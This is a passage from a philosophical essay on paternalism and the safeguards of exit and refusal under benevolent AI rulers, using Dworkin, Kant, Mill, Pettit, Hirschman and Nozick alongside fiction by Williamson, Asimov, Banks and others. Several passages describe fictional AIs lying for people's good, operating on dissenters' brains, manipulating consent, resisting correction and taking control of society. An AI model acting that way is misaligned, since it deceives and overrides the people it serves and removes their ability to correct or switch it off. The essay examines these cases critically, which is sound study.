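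Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only for their own good. Failing to do something can count as interference. The consent condition covers people who never find out about the interference, since they cannot consent to it. The requirement that the motive be only the person's own good excludes much of what machines do to people in these stories. Asimov's Machine ruined Vrasayana for humanity's sake, Special Circumstances blackmailed Gurgeh to bring down an empire, and a slap-drone protects other people from the person it follows. These acts may be wrong, but they are not paternalistic. Closing the smelter is not paternalistic towards Ruth either, if the aim is to protect her children.

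Dworkin finds the first condition the trickiest. He imagines a father who leaves a careless child's share of the money to a sensible sibling, to spend on the careless child's behalf. The careless child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anybody's liberty. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition, which includes interfering with how people make decisions, as well as acting with indifference to their values. An AI adviser is more likely to meet this definition than Dworkin's, because it affects what people decide but rarely stops them from acting.

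Dworkin also separates *soft* from *hard* paternalism. A soft paternalist would stop Arthur only long enough to make sure he knows that a rung is rotten. A hard paternalist would sometimes keep him on the ground even if he knew. A *weak* paternalist interferes only when people choose bad means to their own ends. If Arthur only wants fruit, a weak paternalist might take the ladder and bring him the apples. A *strong* paternalist will also overrule the ends, for example by deciding that Arthur, at seventy-eight, is foolish to care about picking his own apples.

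### Five ways to keep Arthur off the ladder

The AI could use *force* and have a robot lift Arthur down. It could *remove the option* by taking the ladder away. In both cases he knows what has happened, so he can complain or borrow his neighbour's ladder.

A *nudge*, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. The AI might, for example, keep the ladder behind the lawnmower and leave a basket of apples by the door. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein counts warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment as measures that preserve freedom, though he also accepts some bans and mandates, such as compulsory seat belts. Some nudges work on people who don't notice them. Dworkin describes an office where people paid for their coffee more often after somebody hung a painting of eyes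 above the machine. Most of the workers either hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying.

Nudges are mild because people can easily ignore them. But an AI that knew Arthur well enough could find an arrangement that worked on him every time without forbidding anything. When the capability gap is wide, we can tell little from a method's gentleness about how likely people are to get their own way. Under Dworkin's more useful test, a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject the influence on learning about it, and it would then stop working. By this test, the compensation that Asimov's Machines practise limits people's autonomy.

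The AI could also *withhold the truth* or lie, for instance by telling Arthur that the apples are diseased. The ladder is still there and free to use, but he now has a false reason to leave it alone. He can't object to the deception because he doesn't know about it. Asimov's Machines did a version of this if they really kept their reasons secret to spare people's feelings. Dworkin thinks such lies are wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, but defenders of a particular lie can always argue that something does.

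Finally, the AI could *refuse to help* by not holding the ladder. If a neighbour did this, Arthur would ask somebody else, and few people would say the neighbour had interfered with his liberty. But if one system owns the ladders, delivers the food and runs the ambulances, its refusal may have the same effect as a ban.

### The humanoids

Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, three years before the magazine printed "The Evitable Conflict". The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018. In an appreciation for the society, William H. Stoddard presents the story as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's work, in this case earlier stories about kindly robots.

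Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop run by slim black robots called humanoids, whose motto, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. They offer every home a free trial and ask Underhill to sign over his business in exchange for their service. He says he would rather support his own family and take care of himself, but a humanoid tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

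At first the humanoids hardly need force. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more, and the bank stops lending to Underhill's firm because its competitor is so strong. Underhill is so upset that he drives through a red light. The humanoid that stops him explains that it doesn't punish people. It only asks him to drive safely until every car has a humanoid driver, because it considers driving much too dangerous for human beings.

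The humanoids then tighten the rules until they have forbidden anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", according to the Kirkus review of *The Humanoids*. Underhill enjoys working with his hands, and he mends the screen on his kitchen door the evening before the takeover. The next day, a humanoid opens the door for him. His daughter Gay, who had hoped to become a great musician, gives up because the humanoids play far better than she ever will. The humanoids don't let anyone commit suicide, and they operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy.

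The family's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His scientific discovery had led to a war that destroyed his home planet, so he built machines that would look after people and that nobody could misuse. Nobody, including Sledge, can correct them either. He and Underhill try and fail to destroy the central brain, and the humanoids then operate on Sledge. He wakes up cheerful and, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, believes that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their inventor. Within a few days, he is subjected to the most forcible kind of paternalism and lied to for his own good.

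Underhill watches this and feels ill. In a passage quoted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, he tells the humanoids that he is "perfectly happy" and that they won't have to operate on him. He rides home with folded hands because he has nothing left to do. A ruler that treats unhappiness as an illness will soon hear from everyone that they are happy, so it can't rely on those reports.

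Readers have taken the story as a warning about government, but Williamson resisted that reading. Richard Centner, a retired army officer who knew him, recalls in a comment on the Galaxy Press page that when he praised the story as a portrait of well-meaning tyranny, Williamson seemed shocked and said it was about the danger of misused technology. Williamson also traced the feeling behind the story to his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults tried to protect him from every hazard.

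### What the humanoids get wrong

One can put the humanoids' mistake in a formula. A person has good reason to take a risk if

w > p · L

where w is what doing the thing himself is worth to him, p is the chance of the harm, and L is how bad the harm would be. Suppose Arthur has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall each October and would otherwise live another eight years. On average, the apple picking costs him about seven hours of life, so it is worth doing if he would give up seven hours for it. The humanoids can bring him the same apples, so they conclude that he loses nothing by staying on the ground. They set w at zero, which makes any risk too great. By the same reasoning, nobody should cook or drive.

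A defender of kind AI rule could say that the humanoids have a poor idea of what is good for people. This is a fair objection to using the story as an argument against all benevolent rulers. As Dworkin notes, if a person's good includes making his own decisions, then his health and income aren't enough to show whether interference left him better off. A wiser ruler would give proper weight to people making their own decisions.

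The Culture's Minds seem to let people risk their lives. In *Look to Windward*, people raft down rivers of lava for fun, some of them with no backup of their minds to be revived from. The Hub Mind could easily stop them but doesn't.

A ruler can be this tolerant in two ways, though. It can weigh what the lava is worth to each rafter against the risk and let them go if the benefit is greater, or it can let the rafters decide whether the risk is worth it. The two kinds of ruler treat people differently only when the ruler thinks somebody is making a mistake. The novels don't show which kind the Hub is, since a ruler of the first kind that put a very high value on adventure would behave the same way. Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and Philip Pettit each gave reasons to object to the first kind of ruler even if it calculates correctly.

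### Kant on paternal government

In a 1793 essay usually known as "Theory and Practice", Kant described a paternal government, one founded on benevolence like a father's towards his children. Its subjects would depend on the ruler to judge how they should be happy, and on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this the greatest despotism imaginable. He thought that nobody may force another person to be happy in a particular way, and that people may seek happiness as they see fit, as long as they leave others the same freedom.

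This objection applies even if the ruler makes no mistakes. If the first ruler lets Arthur climb, Arthur is like a child whose father has given permission but could have refused. Dworkin summarises the Kantian view as holding that denying adults their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them merely as means to their own good.

Some philosophers reply that people would agree in advance to certain kinds of interference. Dworkin suggests that because we know anyone can become depressed, we might all agree to let others prevent a suicide for long enough to find out whether the person is ill. Arthur might likewise ask the AI to take the ladder away if his balance gets much worse. Taking it would not be paternalistic in that case, because he consented. But if the AI only estimates that he would have asked, the decision still rests on its own judgement.

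Kant's argument also limits what a ruler may do to people without requiring that everyone have a say, and Kant himself thought that women and servants should not vote. An AI that kept the peace, protected everybody's freedom equally and otherwise left people alone might satisfy him. The humanoids clearly would not, but the Minds might within their own society, where they rarely force anybody to do anything.

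### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill discusses an old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill points out that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, then supposes such a despot exists and asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He answers that they would be passive, because few people think hard about questions when their thinking will have no effect. Without public duties such as jury service, which teach people to weigh interests other than their own, they would also stop caring about much beyond their own families.

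A kind despot might try to prevent this by allowing a free press and public debate. People will then form opinions, and eventually most of them will oppose him on something. If he gives way, Mill argues, he has become a constitutional monarch. If he doesn't, he must either silence the opposition or govern permanently against his people's wishes. An AI ruler would face the same choice. It could keep people politically active only by sometimes letting them overrule it when it thinks they are wrong.

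Mill objected to people having no influence at all, but he did not ask for equal influence. In the same book he proposed extra votes for the educated, so he would have accepted some epistocracy.

Mill's claim about character is partly empirical, and his evidence for it is historical. He contrasts the free Greek cities with the provinces of the Persian empire, and the Italian republics with the feudal monarchies. These free cities were often trading centres too, so their energy may have come from commerce as much as from politics. People can also lead active lives outside politics, as the Culture's citizens do with their games, their mountains and their quarrel about cable cars. Citizens of a modern democracy may spend an hour voting every few years, and they learn most of what they know about planning, arguing and taking responsibility from jobs, families and sports clubs.

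This reply works as long as what people do in private still seems worth doing. Gay's music was private, and the humanoids didn't have to ban it. She gave it up because they were so much better at it.

### A part for people to play

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the Culture. He compares its Minds to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's children's book *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children are the main characters, but Aslan musters the army and defeats the witch, so the children have little to do. Likewise, when the Culture's humans want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it. They live for about four hundred years without getting any cleverer. Banks justified the Culture by its good works, but a Mind could do them better and faster. Yudkowsky also asks how rescuing others can give life meaning once nobody is left to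 rescue.

This objection would apply even if the Minds never interfered with anybody, so it is not about paternalism. He would like them to refuse help more often and tell people to work things out for themselves, as the AI did when it wouldn't hold Arthur's ladder.

Yudkowsky doesn't oppose minds greater than ours, but he thinks people should grow into Minds gradually and then decide together what kind of galaxy to make. Until then, he would either keep superintelligences from acting alongside humans or create human-level people whose emotions don't make them feel overshadowed. He also wanted the first superintelligence to have no conscious experience, if possible, so that its makers would not have decided for everyone that humanity had given way to a successor.

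He argues mainly by asking whether you would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. He imagines an opponent replying that nobody could have these things without the Minds, and answers that the Minds are then a drawback people accept in exchange. Many readers would agree that there is a drawback, but the question doesn't show how serious it is, and people who remember famine might accept it gladly.

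The essay's readers offered several answers. One argued that humans need the Minds because some people will always try to seize power and only something like a Mind can stop them. This may be true, but it again gives the Minds the important role. The same reader noted that a handful of the Culture's humans can make the right decision every time, but trillions can't.

The reader also appealed to trade, since a country that is worse at producing everything can still gain by trading with a better one. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If the human makes a widget, the Mind can make one fewer widget and two more gadgets. Another reader replied that this ignores the resources each of them uses. If a human and a Mind use the same amount, the two together can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, whereas two Minds can make 1,000 widgets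 and 2,000 gadgets. Even if the first reader is right, the human has a job but adds only two gadgets to two thousand, which is hardly a leading role.

A third reader pointed out a problem with letting people grow into Minds. Out of six billion people, at least one will want to do it immediately, and everyone else will again have a superior. It seems morally odd to slow that person down because the others aren't ready. Another reader proposed simulated worlds in which everyone is a hero, with characters who would later be glad to have had their false memories. But the creators of these characters would be deceiving people for their own good, and would have designed them to approve of it.

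Yudkowsky's worry is less serious for activities that people value for their own sake. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and Arthur's reason for picking apples isn't that he is the best at it. The worry is more serious for public decisions, where the result matters to others. A town that chooses a worse flood plan because its citizens enjoy governing puts other people at risk for the sake of that enjoyment. A wide capability gap is therefore a greater threat to self-government than to private life.

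### Pettit's master who never interferes

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, the slave is free. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, because the slave lives as he pleases only with the master's permission and has to take care not to lose it. He calls being at a master's mercy *domination*, and defines freedom as its absence. The Culture's lava rafters are in the slave's position if they have no control over the Hub. But interference is not always domination. According to Pettit, as Rost reports, a state can tax people without dominating anyone if its citizens have "equally shared control" over it.

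The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master is so kind that he will almost certainly never interfere, they argue, the slave loses almost no freedom. Pettit replies that on this view a slave could make himself free by flattering his master until the danger of interference went away, though he would still be just as much at the master's mercy.

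Pettit faces a harder objection if the master is a machine. A human master may change his mind, start drinking, or die and leave his slaves to a cruel son. But suppose an AI's makers have fixed its values so firmly that it cannot mistreat anybody. Unlike the kind master, it would have no power to mistreat people, so perhaps it would not dominate them. Rost allows that a more permissive theory might be possible, based on constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference however capable the AI is, but says that this theory does not yet exist.

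Such a theory would have to settle who decides what counts as bad. The First Law was meant to settle this for Asimov's Machines, but on Calvin's account they reinterpreted it. Sledge made humanoids that nobody could turn to evil purposes, and throughout the story they do what he built them to do. People would be safe with a ruler that cannot act badly only if its definition of "badly" matched theirs and kept matching as they changed their minds. To ensure this, they would need some control over the ruler, which is what Pettit asked for. Physical limits are easier to judge, because an AI that can only open and close flood gates clearly can't choose whom people marry, though it could still do a lot of damage.

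Pettit's view also seems to condemn too much. Rost observes that republicans usually deal with domination by reforming the institution responsible, for example by tightening its mandate or replacing its officials, but this doesn't work if the capability gap itself is the source. If the gap alone were enough, an AI that only gave advice would dominate everyone less clever than it, and so would any passing Culture ship. But a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell dominates nobody. An AI dominates people if it can turn its ability into control over their lives, which depends on what it runs, who can stop it, and whether people could manage without it or get away.

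## Leaving as a safeguard

People who defend utopias run by kind AIs often say that nobody has to live under the AIs' rule, because anyone may leave. *Exit* is leaving the society or the system's reach, alone or as a group. Defenders of exit claim that people who stay have consented by staying, that a ruler who can lose its people will treat them well, and that dissenters can live their own way elsewhere. Any one of these claims could be true of a society even if the other two were false.

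### What staying shows

David Hume attacked the claim about consent in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He imagined a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Nobody would say the man accepts the captain's authority by staying on board. Hume thought a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on his wages was in much the same position in his own country.

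Let g be what a person loses, in her own view, from the way her society is run, and c what she would lose by leaving it. She will stay as long as

g < c

and her staying proves nothing more than that. If leaving cost nothing, it would prove a great deal, because she would go over the smallest grievance. Usually leaving costs a lot. The Hutterites, a Christian group who farm together in colonies, own their property in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two men whom a colony had expelled a share of its assets. A Hutterite who begins to doubt his church therefore has to weigh his doubts against starting again with nothing, and his neighbours cannot tell from his presence how serious the doubts are.

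A utopia raises c just by being good. Citizens of Banks's Culture spend about three centuries in the prime of life, so one who detests what Special Circumstances does may still have excellent reasons to stay. If almost everybody stays, it is fair to conclude that life there is good, but not that they approve of everything done there. A tenant who stays in a cheap flat shows only that she likes the rent, and her staying does not entitle her landlord to read her post. If complaining is tiresome and unlikely to work, she will neither leave nor complain, and from outside she will look contented.

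### Customers and critics

The idea that being able to leave a place disciplines its rulers comes from markets. The economist Albert Hirschman examined it in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a government can leave (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is the attachment that leads some of them to stay and complain when they could leave.

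Take a bus company with 10,000 regular passengers who each bring it £500 a year. The buses start to run late, 2,000 passengers buy bicycles, and the company loses £1 million a year. If it could run on time for another £600,000, it has a good reason to do so. In general, departures make improvement worthwhile when

n · v > k

where n is the number of people who would otherwise leave, v is what each of them is worth to the organisation, and k is the cost of putting things right.

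But the passengers who care most about punctuality leave first, and they are also the ones who used to write to the manager. Hirschman discussed the economist Milton Friedman's suggestion that parents could express their views about a school directly by moving their children to another one. He remarked that someone with less training in economics might think the direct way to express views is to express them. A state school may lose little when the most demanding parents leave, and its officials may welcome having fewer complaints.

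Departures also change the balance of votes among those who remain. In a town of 1,000 voters, 400 want the council to stop taking the AI's advice. If half of them move away, the critics fall from 40% of voters to 25%. A council that disliked criticism might therefore offer to pay critics' moving costs.

Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, thinks democratic theorists have focused on votes and voice and left exit to the economists. He argues that exit can be an easy and effective power to use, especially for people to whom nobody listens. He adds that it can also give people a voice, because officials who might lose them have a reason to ask what they want. His model is the school voucher, public money that would let poor parents change schools as rich parents already can. Exit of this kind might well put pressure on a school whose budget depends on its enrolment.

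### A ruler that can do without its people

An AI ruler whose machines do the farming, building and fighting does not need its citizens for this work. The value v is then zero, or negative, because each person uses land and energy. Even if the whole population threatens to leave, n · v never exceeds the cost of any improvement.

Political scientists illustrate the importance of v with the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have taken its money abroad. Workers could not move as easily, so they lacked this influence. Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, extends the point to people who stay and argue. In his model, voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting policy, and it gives them a share of the joint gain from avoiding a departure.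 A citizen who loses 10 under the present policy and would lose 4 by leaving will go unless the ruler gives back 6. If the ruler would lose 20 by her departure, keeping her yields a gain of 14 that she can bargain over, but there is no such gain if the ruler would lose nothing.

The Culture's Minds are close to this second case, since they need nothing from their humans. Banks writes that they mainly want to experience and understand things, which they can do whether or not humans are aboard.

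A kind ruler wants people to be happy, so it would take their departure as a sign that something was wrong and look for the cause. This is useful, but exit was supposed to protect people from a ruler that might not be kind, and this response depends on the ruler being kind. A departure also gives the ruler little information about what is wrong. Pettit gives the example of a drinker who asks a friend to keep the alcohol cupboard locked. As Taylor (2016) points out, the friend can serve the drinker's interests because the drinker has told him what to do. If the drinker had moved out instead, the friend would have had to guess what to do.

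The Minds might also want people to stay for the sake of their own reputations. A Hub whose fifty billion inhabitants all left would presumably have to explain itself to other Minds, so it might place some value on each inhabitant. This concern for reputation could protect people in a society with many Minds, though the ship that reads people's thoughts has put up with its peers' contempt for a long time. It could not protect them under a single AI, which would have no peers.

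People can sometimes change a government because they have no way to leave. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, even cautious people may join a protest because nobody can live without water. He may back down at the first signs of protest because he realises he misjudged them. If only some people can leave, that could do harm, because the boldest protesters may go before the rest have organised. But an AI that predicts people well would learn little from a protest, and if it doesn't need people, it has less to fear from one.

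### Nozick's framework

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to build a utopia around the right to leave. He asks readers to imagine that anyone can create any world they like, and that its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather live in another lasting world. If a village gains 30 units of value from having a baker, other villages will offer her almost 30 to move, so she ends up with roughly what she adds, and nobody can exploit her for long.

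Nobody can create worlds, so Nozick proposes a framework in which people found, join and leave communities of any kind, including very strict ones, as long as no community imposes itself on the others. A minimal state keeps the peace between them and protects the right to leave. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his argument that people and their relationships are so complicated that, even if one ideal pattern for society existed, nobody would be likely to arrive at it by planning. He prefers filtering, in which people try many communities and drop the ones they don't like.

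A superintelligence weakens the case against planning, since it might cope with the complexity. It also weakens the baker's position. Minds can supply all the bread their world wants, so they gain nothing by bidding for her. Other people still value her as much as before and could found a village with her, but they will need their own land, tools and protection. Filtering remains a useful check on the planner, but only if the communities are independent experiments. If one AI advises all of them, people who move between them are comparing the variations it has allowed.

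*Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, by Natural Rights Libertarian, discusses the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's objection that the minimal state would itself spoil Nozick's framework, because people could leave any community but would remain under the state that protects their right to leave. If Nozick's state is tolerable, it is because it does so little.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a much more active guardian in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, one of several futures in the book, a single superintelligence runs the world and divides it into sectors for different tastes, including art, religious life and traditional ways of living. Each sector has its own rules, and people may move between them. The AI watches everybody and enforces some rules everywhere, such as bans on harming others and on building a rival superintelligence. Most people know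 they live in a dictatorship and are happy with it.

Tegmark's sectors allow much more variety than most countries do. Someone who finds the religious sector stifling can move to the art sector, where she will have new neighbours and different local rules, but she will be under surveillance there too. The ban on rival superintelligences may be a sensible precaution, since a second one could be dangerous, but it also denies a group what it might need to live beyond the first one's reach.

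People on Asimov's Earth can't escape the Machines by moving. A steelworker who dislikes the Northern Region's Machine can only move to another Region, whose Machine trusts the Northern one. Other stories in *I, Robot* have mines and stations in space, but nobody in "The Evitable Conflict" suggests emigrating there.

### Leaving the Culture

The Culture is the best test case because people do leave it. According to Banks, some of them are would-be tyrants who aren't satisfied by even the most absorbing virtual games, so they move to a civilisation that offers the rewards they want. They lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact supervises their arrival so they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals, and can interfere later if it sees fit. People may also own starships that no AI controls, but Contact will follow them and stop the owners from playing God on backward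 planets.

Most of this is reasonable, because the locals never agreed to take in a megalomaniac with advanced weapons. Machines with similar personality problems may accept a redesign, take a limited role, or go into a "similarly constrained exile". But a person who leaves remains subject to Contact's judgement, which is domination in Pettit's sense even if Contact never interferes. Contact may also decide to reform the place she has moved to. Someone who left for Chel because she admired its castes would have found the Culture secretly working to abolish them.

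A gentler case comes from "The State of the Art" (1989), a novella in which a Contact ship secretly visits Earth in the 1970s. Linter, a crew member, falls in love with Earth and decides to stay. He asks the ship to remove his body's Culture enhancements so that he can live as people there do. Diziet Sma thinks this is a terrible mistake and tries to talk him out of it, but the ship does what he asks. He is later stabbed to death in New York. The Culture accepts a real loss to respect his choice, and few governments would do as much for a citizen who wanted something so foolish. But Linter can become an ordinary human only because the ship agrees to operate.

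### The Peace faction

A far larger group left just before the Idiran War. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to go to war, and the minority that voted against it, the Peace faction, declared itself neutral. The two sides never completely reunited after the war. Many in the Peace faction preferred to stay outside as long as the main Culture would not renounce the future use of force. Banks writes that the fragments still include millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems.

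The pacifists' departure is strong evidence that dissenters in the Culture can leave and live on their own terms. Few governments at war would let a province declare itself neutral and keep its ships. It is weak evidence that leaving restrains anyone, since the majority fought the war anyway and kept the right to fight others. The departure presumably also removed the pacifists' votes from all later ballots on the use of force.

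Voting by habitat leaves some people outvoted. If an Orbital of fifty billion chose neutrality by 60 per cent to 40, twenty billion people would have to accept it or move. Ships that took ten million passengers each would need 2,000 trips to carry them all. The Culture could probably manage this, if enough ships were willing.

Banks argues that rebellion is easier in space than on a planet, where an army can surround an enclave. Ships and habitats have to be nearly self-sufficient, so a state can do little to control them short of destroying them, and it would then lose whatever they produced. That loss would deter only a ruler who wants what the rebels make, though a ruler who doesn't might not care enough to chase them.

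Banks's argument also concerns a ship's freedom from a state. The humans aboard a Culture ship can break away from the Culture when the ship does, but they would need some other means to break from the ship itself. An Orbital's inhabitants are in a similar position with their Hub. Banks's essay includes no example of humans seceding against the wishes of their own Mind.

The faction's human members therefore seem to have been able to leave in comfort because their machines came with them. Each of Contact's largest ships carries all of the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the Culture can, so a faction with one such ship would have to give up very little. Linter, who left without machines, gave up nearly everything. Leaving was worthwhile for the faction because it got away from a policy it thought wrong. But its human members still live under Minds, so if the Culture is under AI rule,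 they have not left it.

### What leavers need

People who want to leave need a place to go that the ruler doesn't run and that will let them in. Even good societies don't always welcome newcomers. The Culture, for example, doesn't encourage immigration, which Banks thinks looks too much like disguised colonialism.

They also need to be able to leave without losing too much. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), an article on minority groups that mistreat some of their own members, criticises the right of exit as a solution because it leaves the choice to the individual member, who is likely to suffer further financial and emotional distress if she leaves. In a society with superhuman machines, most of what a leaver loses is knowledge, which the ruler can copy without giving anything up. The Culture could give leavers its medicine and be no poorer. It withholds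 the medicine to protect the civilisations they join, which is a good reason to withhold weapons but a much weaker one to withhold medicine that leavers use only on themselves.

The ruler must not have *shaped the choice* so that hardly anyone would think of leaving. Nozick foresaw that some communities would keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. The Culture doesn't need to hide anything, since its citizens travel a great deal and up to a tenth may be in space at any one time. But Banks writes that their education teaches them from the start how lucky they are to be there, and much of what they know of other societies comes from the network that their Hub runs. What they learn may well be true, but a citizen who wanted to check would do best to spend a year somewhere else before deciding, and she could risk that only if she were able to come back.

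*Provision for children* is harder. Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that a right of exit does least for those who most need it. In many religious and cultural groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and are taught to obey, so as adults they may be legally free to leave but unable to do so. Kukathas, whom Okin criticises, relies on a formal right to leave, though the summary of his later chapter *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) accepts that the nature of this right depends on the group, the society outside and the leaver's own status. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* similarly objects that isolated communities in Nozick's utopia could raise children who know of no other way of life and couldn't cope with one.

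The Culture counts depriving a child of education as maltreatment, so people close to the child may step in, which deals with Okin's worst cases. But a well-educated twenty-year-old on an Orbital has probably never had to earn a living or avoid illness, because machines have always taken care of both. She is no better prepared than Okin's girls for life outside. Leaving would be a realistic option only if someone taught every child to live without the machines, perhaps for a few months, and most parents would question the need for that.

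Finally, people who leave need *safety afterwards*. Simmons's Ousters lived beyond the Hegemony's rule, but the TechnoCore still blamed them for its own attack. People who have left are easy to cast as enemies, since few of those who stayed know them well enough to doubt the accusation.

| | Somewhere to go | Bearable cost | Choice the ruler hasn't shaped | Provision for children | Safety afterwards |
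|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person leaving the Culture | Yes | Loses its technology | Doubtful | Good schooling, little practice | Contact may interfere |
| The Peace faction | Yes | Low | Doubtful | Its habitats come too | Yes, so far |
| Asimov's Earth | No | Does not arise | No | Does not arise | No |
| Tegmark's sectors | Only other sectors | Low | No | Up to the AI | Up to the AI |

Somebody has to guarantee these conditions. Carson argues in *Exit and Voice* that exit cannot replace democracy because some things, such as a workplace or a power grid, must have a single policy. If the people involved have no say in that policy, they can only submit or leave. The rules about leaving are also a policy of this kind. They cover what leavers may take with them, what children learn about the outside, and when it is right to interfere with people who have gone. A would-be leaver needs a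 say in these rules while she is still there.

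## Refusing, and switching the system off

Most people will never leave, so what they can refuse at home matters more to them than the terms for leaving. *Refusal* is staying in the society while declining the system's advice, help or authority. Arthur refuses when he listens to the AI's warning about his ladder and climbs it anyway. A town refuses when it decides that the AI will have no part in running its primary school. *Revocation* is a collective decision to withdraw the system's role or switch it off, as when the voters take back control of flood planning.

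Arthur's refusal protects him if the AI is wrong about him. Keeping the AI out of the school protects a whole activity, so that teachers don't have to defend their way of working one recommendation at a time, and it lets the town see how people manage there without the system. Neither measure helps if the system has a fault that affects everybody, which is what revocation is meant for.

Asimov's Machines let people refuse and then adjust for the refusal, while Williamson's humanoids don't let people refuse. In the stories below, the AI respects refusal or accepts removal, but people still lose control.

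### Consent from an expert persuader

"Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), written under the pseudonym Iceman, is fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. As TV Tropes summarises it, an AI researcher named Hanna, whose studio makes an online game, builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to look after the players. Its only aim is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It finds a way to move people's minds into the game, which destroys their bodies, and it wants to move everyone. Hanna's rules forbid it to move anyone without consent or to coerce anyone into agreeing.

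Almost everybody agrees to move. Their consent doesn't have to be informed. People only have to say the right words, and the AI may arrange their circumstances as long as they make the final choice. It persuades David, a lonely student, by playing on his failures with women. Lars, who works with Hanna, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at one of the AI's centres, and TV Tropes contributors suspect that the AI put much more alcohol into his blood. He agrees to move and spends a miserable month as a pony. Then he learns that the AI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, though he would have refused this at first. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change, and the AI stares at him until he realises that it has done so.

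A ban on lying would not have saved him, because when the AI has to tell the truth, it manipulates people with true statements.

It also never stops asking. TV Tropes notes that a single yes counts even if someone says it in anger or frustration. A refusal therefore lasts until the next request, while consent lasts for ever. Suppose the AI asks a woman once a day and there is one chance in a thousand that she gives in. The chance that she has given in after n days is

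1 − 0.999^n

After ten years it is about 97 per cent, although she was almost certain to refuse on any particular day.

When a persuader is this skilled, a person's consent is also almost no evidence that an offer is good for them. Suppose a careful woman accepts 80 per cent of the offers that are good for her and 20 per cent of those that are bad. She is four times as likely to accept a good offer as a bad one, so an onlooker can learn something from her acceptance. If an expert persuader can get her to accept 99 per cent of the good offers and 98 per cent of the bad ones, the onlooker learns almost nothing from it. One could find out which case applies by asking whether the same adviser could have got her to agree to the opposite.

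The AI's defenders can point out that people in the game stay healthy and don't age, that many of the first to move were dying, and that one was a girl running away from an abusive mother. These early arrivals might well have given the same answer to a doctor who laid out the facts and left them alone to think. But nobody could distinguish their consent from Lars's by looking at the record, since the rule only requires people to say the words.

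### Keeping part of life out of reach

Old Order Amish communities in North America decide together which technologies to allow, and many don't let their members plough with tractors. The decision has to be collective, because a farmer who gave up his tractor by himself would have to compete with neighbours who kept theirs. The arrangement also depends on the country around them, which leaves them alone and supplies hospitals and buyers for their crops.

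People in "Friendship Is Optimal" who want to go on living on Earth have nothing like this. No one forces them to move into the game, but people in essential, dull jobs leave early, and Lars complains before he moves that his money is losing its value. Someone who wants an ordinary life in an ordinary town needs a plumber, a dentist and a bus driver. She can refuse to move, but each of her neighbours has a right to consent, and every departure gives those who remain another reason to go.

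The AI never persuades the last man on Earth. After he dies, it breaks up the planet to build more computers. Hanna's rule protected only his mind and body.

Anyone who decides what to keep out of an AI's reach has to think of everything worth protecting. In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a programmer who nearly manages this raises a young AI to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions. It must not want to lie, to arrange people's lives for them or, above all, to tamper with their minds. One day it becomes immensely powerful in about three hours. Stephen Grass, a married man, wakes in a cell on Mars with his youth restored, beside a beautiful woman whom the AI made five minutes earlier. The AI explains that men and women can't make each other as happy as they could be, and that it is unwilling to alter their minds to change this. It has therefore sent all the men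 to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has made ideal companions for both.

The AI knows that Stephen doesn't want this and could predict every argument he might make. It also knows that people would have programmed it differently if they had foreseen the result, but their objections are not on the list.

The precautions have some effect. Stephen still has his own mind, so he is horrified, whereas Lars comes to enjoy his new life. A longer list might also have protected marriages, but a sufficiently powerful AI can always look for ways to increase happiness by changing things nobody thought to list.

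### A ruler that goes when ninety per cent ask

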